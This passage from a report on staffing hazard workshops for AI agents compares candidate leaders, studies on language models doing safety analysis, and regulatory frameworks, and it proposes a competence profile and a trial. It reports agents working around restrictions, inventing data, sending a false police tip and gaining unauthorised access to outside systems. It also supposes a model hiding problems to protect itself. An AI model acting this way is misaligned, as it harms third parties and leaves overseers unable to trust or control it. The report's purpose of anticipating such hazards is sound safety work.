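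None of the four categories matches the LATE row, but LATE would have been useful at another node, the report to the employee. If the team had gone on to that node, it could have asked who else needs to know when the agent does something wrong, and how soon. The police learned of the false tip on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it.

These matches show that guide words can describe some of the incidents, but not that a team would have thought of them in June. Whoever writes such an example after October 2026 already knows what the models did and can easily pick a cause like the page that fails to load. The evaluators in Suokas and Pyy's study had the same advantage when they judged which accidents a HAZOP would have foreseen.

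In most of the incidents, when Claude could not complete a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. This pattern, which Anthropic calls "persistence", is a more useful result for future studies. On a worksheet, the reseller's form and the invented phone number look like separate problems with separate causes, but persistence could produce both. Unlike a blocked pump, an agent may look for another way to finish its task, so the leader could ask at every node, "What will it do if it can't finish this step?"

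Many of the incidents were discovered in tests, so a leader who asks for an overnight trial should treat it as a possible source of harm. Park also describes an earlier case in which a partner's configuration error left a cybersecurity test connected to the internet, and Claude gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. By the time it published its October findings, Anthropic had switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its security and monitoring measures worked. Whitty and Foord distrust teams who say that every drawing is accurate, and the same distrust seems just as appropriate when a developer says that the test environment is isolated.

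### Sorting the skills

The table sorts a leader's skills by how well they seem to transfer and lists the support for each judgement. Nobody has compared leaders in AI hazard workshops, so even the best-supported judgements rely on indirect evidence.

| Skill or habit | For agents | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drawing people out | Carries over | Research on other kinds of group |
| Neutral questioning | Carries over | Practitioners' judgement; research on anchoring outside HAZOP |
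| Pacing | Carries over | Practitioners' judgement; Menon and colleagues ran out of time |
| Recording | Carries over, with more to record | Practitioners' judgement |
| Choosing nodes and guide words | Needs remaking | Two published adaptations, neither tested against ordinary HAZOP |
| Judging what is credible | Needs remaking | Incidents reported by Anthropic; arithmetic |
| Trusting a closed list of causes | May mislead | Two hazards missing from BS 8611; arguments in *ARGOS* |

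Skill at drawing people out should carry over because it depends more on the people in the room than on the system they are studying. In a workshop on the form-filling agent, the most senior person might be the researcher who trained the model, while the person who has seen the agent invent phone numbers might be a junior employee who handles complaints. That employee could stay silent for the same reasons as the operator who once saw a vessel buckle. A leading question such as "It always waits for approval, doesn't it?" would be as harmful here as it is at a plant.

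Pacing may matter even more than it does at a plant. If the team gives each of the five nodes three properties and applies all eleven of BSI's guide words, it will have 165 pairings to consider. At the 17.3 worksheet lines an hour that Turner measured in the North Sea, one line for each would take about nine and a half hours. Many pairings would be meaningless, but the team would have less experience to draw on when deciding which to skip.

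The scribe has to record more in the worksheet header for an agent than for a plant. A drawing's number and revision are enough to identify what the team studied in a plant, but for an agent the scribe needs the model version, the full text of its standing instructions, and the tools and permissions it had. If the developer later switches to a newer model, the team needs to recheck every row that relied on the old model's behaviour, even though the diagram hasn't changed. The scribe can also attach the record of an actual run to a row. Anthropic found most of its incidents by reviewing such records.

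A plant leader's sense of what is credible could be badly wrong for agents, because they may repeat a task far more often. Suppose something goes wrong once in 10,000 operations. With a tank filled twice a week, the failure would happen about once a century, and a team might reasonably move on. With an agent that handles 2,000 forms a day, it would happen about every five days. Testers also repeat tasks for this reason. According to Park, Anthropic runs each evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times, which brings out rare behaviour as well as measuring average performance.

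The "double jeopardy" argument is even weaker here than at a plant. Two valves from different makers may well fail independently, but an agent's plan, tool call and report all come from the same model. If the model misreads the employee's request as four colleagues instead of three, it may plan for four, register four and report that everything went as requested. A team that multiplied the three small probabilities of error would greatly underestimate the risk.

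The habit most likely to mislead an experienced leader is closing a node when the usual causes run out. This is often reasonable at a plant, where the team knows most of the ways a level transmitter can fail. With an agent, the team may only have run out of familiar ideas. The published lists are still worth using, but preferably after the team has offered its own causes. If the leader reads out OWASP's ten items first, people may spend the session deciding which of the ten applies, as Whitty and Foord found with long lists of guide words.

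## Who could lead hazard workshops on language models and agents?

No profession yet trains people to lead hazard workshops on agents, so a company that wants to hold one for its form-filling agent has to find a leader from a neighbouring field. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) divides competence in safety engineering into five parts: knowledge of the system, knowledge of standards, operational experience, understanding of context, and judgement. Siddique thinks no single professional is strongest in all five. Each of the obvious candidates to lead a workshop has a clear gap.

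Nobody appears to have tested these candidates against each other. The ratings in the table are judgements, and individuals will vary a great deal.

| Candidate | Method | Knowledge of agents | Independence | Supply | Hazard most likely missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Process-industry HAZOP leader | Strong | Weak | Strong | Good | Agent finds a way round a safeguard |
| System-safety engineer (aviation, rail, defence) | Strong | Moderate | Usually strong | Moderate | Behaviour that changes with the wording of a request |
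| Machine-learning researcher | Weak | Strong | Weak if employed by the developer | Scarce | People stop checking the agent's work |
| Red-team lead | Moderate | Strong | Varies | Scarce | Harm in ordinary use, with no attacker |
| Human-factors specialist or workshop facilitator | Moderate | Weak | Strong | Probably good | Safeguard that fails together with the agent |
| Trained facilitator with a technical co-leader | Strong | Strong | Depends on the co-leader | Limited by co-leaders | Something each assumes the other has checked |

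### Borrowing a leader

Process-industry leaders have the most practice at running a structured search, and Bridges says he alone has taught thousands of them. However, their expectations of how equipment behaves don't fully carry over to agents. For example, a team might list "browser allows only approved sites" as the safeguard against an agent sending staff details to a stranger. A plant leader might accept this and move on, although the agent could still email the details to an address it found elsewhere.

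System-safety engineers are more used to software and to people sharing control with automation, and some already know STPA. They also expect to trace each requirement to the part of the system that meets it. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in their templates for arguing that autonomous systems are safe, point out that with machine learning an engineer can link a requirement to training data or test cases, but typically not to the elements of the model that carry it out. An agent required to register "the named staff" could therefore pass every test that names them and still register all forty people in a department when an employee writes "sign up the team".

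A machine-learning researcher could suggest that test and run it the same afternoon, but has less reason to think about an employee who has approved 200 correct forms and clicks "approve" on the next one without reading it. A researcher who trained the model is also in the same position as a plant's design engineer. Good machine-learning researchers are hard to hire, too. The chairs who led the drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI, call the market for world-class talent willing to work in government "extremely tight".

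Red-team leads organise people who try to make a model misbehave, often by acting as attackers. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* rejected HAZOP for its own analysis partly because the method assumes a clear design intent and does not account for an adversary, so a workshop on an agent would benefit from including a red-teamer. A red-teamer leading the workshop, though, might spend the day on hidden instructions in web pages and never reach the slow registration site that makes the agent pay twice. Red teams also tend to record only what they broke, so, as with recording by exception, readers can't be sure what else was examined.

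Human-factors specialists and facilitators of participatory workshops would probably be best at getting the junior employee who handles complaints to speak. They would probably also notice the careless approval. But they may not question a technical safeguard that sounds independent, such as a second copy of the model checking the first.

### A facilitator with a technical co-leader

For an agent that could do serious harm, it is probably best to have two people lead the workshop. A trained facilitator, ideally a HAZOP leader or system-safety engineer, runs the meeting and decides when a node is complete. A technical co-leader asks what each safeguard depends on, proposes trial runs and tells the facilitator when a confident answer needs checking. The co-leader's role is close to that of the independent process engineer whom Eames recommends for plants, but the co-leader also helps to choose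 the nodes.

The co-leader should come from outside the team that built the agent. Otherwise the facilitator, who can't judge the answers, relies on the person with most reason to defend them. The two should also agree before the meeting on who does what. If the developer says that the test environment is isolated, each may assume the other has checked.

The supply of facilitators is less of a problem for the largest developers. The EU chairs assumed when drafting their chapter that its rules would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, and a few dozen pairs could serve them all. Far more companies merely use agents, and most of those will have to make do with one leader and a borrowed engineer.

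### A language model as leader

A language model would be a cheap facilitator, available at any hour and unaffected by disapproving looks from senior engineers. No published study appears to have used one to lead a meeting, so the closest evidence comes from cases where models did the whole analysis alone.

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same plant drawing and prompt, and compared their worksheets with one that experts had prepared. All four scored above 86 per cent for similarity to the experts' text, but only 19 to 37 per cent of their scenarios were valid. Gemini produced the most scenarios, at 34.3 per worksheet. Even if 37 per cent of those were valid, about 22 would be wrong. A manager who judged these worksheets by how professional they looked would greatly overestimate their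 accuracy.

The models also proposed procedures as safeguards, such as telling an operator to check something, far more often than equipment. The equivalent on an agent's worksheet would be adding another line to the agent's instructions when the submit button needs a lock.

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine more recent models, including GPT-5.5, on cases from real car projects. All 3,000 cases in its collection involve a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't. Engineers had rated how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it, and those ratings determine a safety grade. For the grade, the best model had a macro-F1 score of 0.261, where 1 is perfect and rare grades count as much as common ones. A few hand-written rules beat 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt at rating controllability.

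When the models were asked to write out their reasoning, the share of cases that needed special safety measures but that they graded as needing none rose from 14.9 to 41.0 per cent. A leader who closed scenarios on the basis of such reasoning could miss real hazards, as could a designer who can always explain why something can't happen.

Wu and colleagues say that models often produce plausible hazard descriptions, but the descriptions' scores were mixed. The models nearly always identified who was at risk, but none scored above 0.2 out of 1 for matching the engineers' chain from situation to event. They tended to leave out details such as a slippery road. The scoring may be partly unfair, because in one printed example the engineers' answer mentions a downhill road that the printed scenario does not.

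A workshop leader must also listen to answers and ask follow-up questions. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and another systems method on their own, and found that neither followed up on its own earlier outputs. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) got a more hopeful result in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, where they applied STPA to a car's emergency braking and to a system for managing electricity demand. They concluded that ChatGPT may be inadequate without human intervention, but may outperform experts if people design the collaboration carefully.

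Developers have released stronger models since these studies, and the best ones now probably make fewer errors than the studies reported. But better reasoning alone would not reveal facts that nobody has written down. In the tank example, no drawing showed that drivers run the pump by hand. This is the kind of hazard a model leading the workshop would be most likely to miss, unless it could get a reluctant operator to talk, which none of these studies tested.

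### A language model as prompter

Models look more useful when they suggest ideas for people to judge. Mylius thinks structured methods make this easier because they divide the analysis into small tasks and produce a record that people can check.

In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) used language models to look for possible failures in radiotherapy planning software that experts had already analysed twice. Physicists and software developers with at least three years' experience of the software each questioned a model of their choice, and together they collected 190 possible failures. They discarded 44 as vague or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates. The remaining 79 were not listed in the earlier studies, and three of them scored above the team's threshold for high risk. All three concerned unclear roles, for example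 when everyone assumes that somebody else has checked the treatment plan. A pair of workshop leaders could also each assume that the other had checked something.

It is hard to know how much the models helped, because the study had no comparison group of experts who spent the same time looking again without a model. Such a group might also have found new failures. Still, adding three serious failures after two expert studies is a good result for fairly little effort.

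The models' scores were much less useful. Their average risk score was 110, against 36 from the experts, because the models rated failures as more severe and harder to detect. In cybersecurity, however, *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* found that five models rated risks lower than human experts did, by 1.66 points on average. A team therefore can't correct a model's scores by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

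When the model speaks may matter as much as what it suggests. Many trials have a model draft the analysis and experts review it, as Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, did for a portable water plant. Siddique argues that this narrows the reviewers' thinking, and illustrates the point with a calculation. Suppose an engineer alone finds 85 per cent of the safety issues and a model alone finds 65 per cent. An engineer who starts from the model's list thinks of fewer possibilities (a factor of 0.8), has little time left after checking what is there (0.3), and drops some findings that the model doesn't share (0.7). The chance of catching something the model missed falls to:

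0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.14

Together they find 70 per cent (0.65 + 0.35 × 0.14), which is less than the engineer finds alone. If the engineer works first and the model then suggests additions, Siddique's formula gives 90 per cent.

Managers may also cut the time for analysis because the model is so fast. Siddique includes a 40 per cent cut when the model goes first. Although the paper says that such cuts also affect an engineer who goes first, the formula for that case leaves them out. Putting the same cut into every case changes the result:

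| Arrangement | Full time | Time cut by 40 per cent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer alone | 85% | 51% |
| Model first, engineer reviews | 70% | 68% |
| Engineer first, model adds | 90% | 67% |

On these numbers, letting people go first helps a great deal if they keep their time and not at all if they lose it. Siddique says plainly that the factors are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety work. A strong enough model would also change the advice. With the time cut, reviewing the model's list would match an engineer with full time once the model alone found about 84 per cent. (The paper says 74, but its formula doesn't give that figure.)

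For now, it is safer to let the team finish a node before asking the model what is missing. The scribe should mark the rows that came from the model, so that later readers can see how much the team found on its own.

### A language model as scribe

New South Wales warned in 2011 that recording software does not replace an experienced chairperson and secretary. Such software then mostly stored what somebody typed, but a language model can write the worksheet rows. *Improving HAZOP Quality and Decreasing Time Using Large Language Models*, an article by the vendor Kenexis, describes using a language model to turn transcripts of HAZOP meetings into records.

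A transcript would preserve details that human scribes often lose, such as the operator's story about the buckled vessel, but it contains only what people said. If the team says "high level, check the alarm", a model might write "High level in storage tank may lead to overflow; verify that the high-level alarm functions correctly." This entry still omits that the alarm depends on the faulty transmitter, and because it looks finished, readers are less likely to notice the gap than they would be in a clumsy entry.

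The New South Wales Department of Planning's advice about the secretary therefore still holds, though the job may change. The model can draft entries while a person who understands the system watches the screen and interrupts when an entry is vague. A model working alone is most likely to omit a hazard that the team only half described.

### When a model examines a relative

Companies will be tempted to use the same model for the agent and for the hazard analysis, because they already pay for it. This would be like asking a plant's designer to lead the study and also give the second opinion. A model that fills gaps in forms with invented phone numbers may also treat an invented number in the agent's records as normal. It could even hide a problem if it had learned to protect itself or its copies.

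Using a different company's model helps with concealment but may not help enough with blind spots. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models and experts listed the weaknesses of research papers on microbes and cancer. The models tended to name similar weaknesses, while the experts generally named different, complementary ones. If hazard analysis works the same way, three models may find little more than one would, and their agreement would make a capture-recapture estimate of the missed hazards too low.

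Wu and colleagues found some evidence against favouritism when they used a Qwen model to mark answers, including answers from other Qwen models. Its marks agreed with experts' ratings about as well as GPT-5.5's did, with no correlation differing by more than 0.027. However, marking with the right answer available is much easier than searching for a hazard that nobody has listed.

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, come closest to a direct test. They built a tool that uses language models for STPA, had it analyse its own design, and checked whether its output covered 29 safety principles, such as keeping a log of every call to the model. A strong pair of Claude models covered 18 of the 21 principles for writing an analysis and all eight for governing the tool, while a weaker pair covered 12 of the 21 and three of the eight.

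The scoring relied on matching word patterns, so a passing mention could count as coverage, and a language model used as a cross-check agreed with the scores only modestly. Tetteh and colleagues also report that one of their earlier results failed to replicate. More importantly, the tool examined the system around the models: logs, version numbers and the step that releases a report. A model may be quite good at finding hazards there, but the experiment doesn't show that it can find recurring faults in its own behaviour. A team should rely on trial runs and on people who have read the records to find those faults.

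### What rules and frameworks ask

Bloomfield and colleagues come closest to specifying who should do this work. Their templates, written for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, call for suitably qualified and experienced people to carry out the hazard analysis. A company should show evidence of these people's background, expertise and qualifications, and can strengthen that evidence with training in specific areas. The group should include end users, safety experts and people who know the type of machine learning involved.

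The templates are guidance for autonomous systems such as vehicles, and they don't specify a leader. They list "SQEP are hard to find" among ten reasons to doubt a hazard analysis, using the British abbreviation for suitably qualified and experienced personnel. The suggested remedies are to train staff and expand the team. The shortage matters beyond this one item because the remedies for five of the other nine doubts rely on the same people.

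The EU code is a voluntary way for providers of the most advanced models to comply with the AI Act. It requires a company's safety framework to describe who is responsible for assessing and reducing systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from these models. The law firm BCLP adds that senior management should oversee this where appropriate. These provisions make someone accountable, but they don't ensure that anyone in a workshop knows how to search for hazards.

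ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes risk identification under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as compiling a list of risks from the types in an appendix. The code does not appear to set a qualification for whoever leads this step. It seems to focus more on the people who test models, although they can measure a risk only after someone has thought of it. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, published an example framework that follows the code. Its contents list has a heading for "Qualified model evaluation teams" but none for qualified teams to identify risks. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code also requires independent outside evaluators, with exemptions.

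International standards offer little more. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* reported in June 2026 that no established risk-management standard for general-purpose AI existed. Siddique discusses a draft, ISO/IEC TS 22440-1, on how to qualify AI tools for safety work. The draft covers whether a tool's output is correct, but Siddique objects that it doesn't cover how that output affects the people who review it. Neither paper mentions a standard for who should lead a hazard workshop on a language model.

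Developers' own frameworks don't appear to address this question either. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches* combined published frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with other public documents and current law to describe a typical developer. It found no named party responsible for carrying out the assessment of catastrophic risk, although Californian law requires one. The paper acknowledges that companies may have assigned the job internally, but outsiders can't tell who does the assessment, let alone whether that person has ever led a hazard study.

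### A proposed competence profile

The profile below is a proposal. No study supports its numbers, which are starting points for debate. Two people can meet the profile jointly, but both need to be independent.

| The leader or pair should | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Run a structured hazard study | Ten sessions led, with an experienced leader observing at least two |
| Turn a vague purpose into a design intent | Given "it fills in the form correctly", writes an intent with counts, names and time limits in 30 minutes |
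| See what a safeguard depends on | Picks out the safeguards that rely on the agent's own model from a diagram of ten |
| Know how agents fail in practice | Two days reading run records and two days trying to break an agent |
| Draw out what people know | In a practice session, gets a quiet participant to reveal a fact that only they hold |
| Produce a usable record | An engineer who missed the meeting can reproduce a failure from its worksheet row |
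| Be independent | Did not build the agent and does not report to the manager who wants to release it |

The practice session is the most useful of these tests because it measures a result, while most facilitation tests rely on impressions. An assessor gives one participant a card that reads, for example, "Staff share a login, so anyone can approve a form", and tells them to mention it only if somebody asks about approvals. The assessor then checks whether the fact appears in the worksheet. Assessors would need to change the cards often. Leaders should repeat the test on failures each year, because their knowledge of agents will go out of date faster than their knowledge of meetings.

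### A proposed trial

A company could give two similar teams the same agent and different leaders to test whether leaders who meet the profile help teams find more hazards. For instance, a HAZOP leader and a technical co-leader could lead one team, and a machine-learning researcher could lead the other. Agents suit this trial better than plants because a company can give both teams exact copies.

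Before the workshops, people outside both teams plant 20 hazards in the agent and its documents. They might remove the program that blocks a second submission, or set approvals to expire after ten hours instead of ten minutes. They run the agent until each planted hazard has caused at least one failure, to prove it is real. A security specialist, a safety engineer and a machine-learning researcher should each plant some of the hazards, because using only one planter would give an advantage to the leader who thinks most like that person. A few hazards should appear only on cards held by team members.

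Assessors who don't know who led which team then count the planted hazards in each worksheet, accepting an entry only if an engineer could act on it. They check the remaining entries with trial runs, so that a team gains nothing by listing every hazard it can imagine. The overlap between the two teams' other findings gives a rough minimum for the number of hazards both missed.

Later incidents provide a further check, but if the company fixes what the teams found, only the hazards they missed can still cause incidents, and both teams will look worse than they were. With software, the company can avoid this by running an unfixed copy of the system on the same requests in an isolated environment. The assessors then count how many of the copy's failures each worksheet had predicted.

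Comparing one pair of workshops would reveal little about the effect of the leader, because one team may know more than the other. If the share of planted hazards found has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points between teams, and a better leader adds 10 points, a trial would need about 23 teams for each kind of leader to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With six people per team meeting for two days, that comes to 552 person-days. Having each team study two agents, one under each kind of leader, would reduce the number of teams needed, because it removes much of the difference between teams. A pilot with two teams would still be worth running first, to find out whether assessors can agree on what counts as finding a planted hazard.
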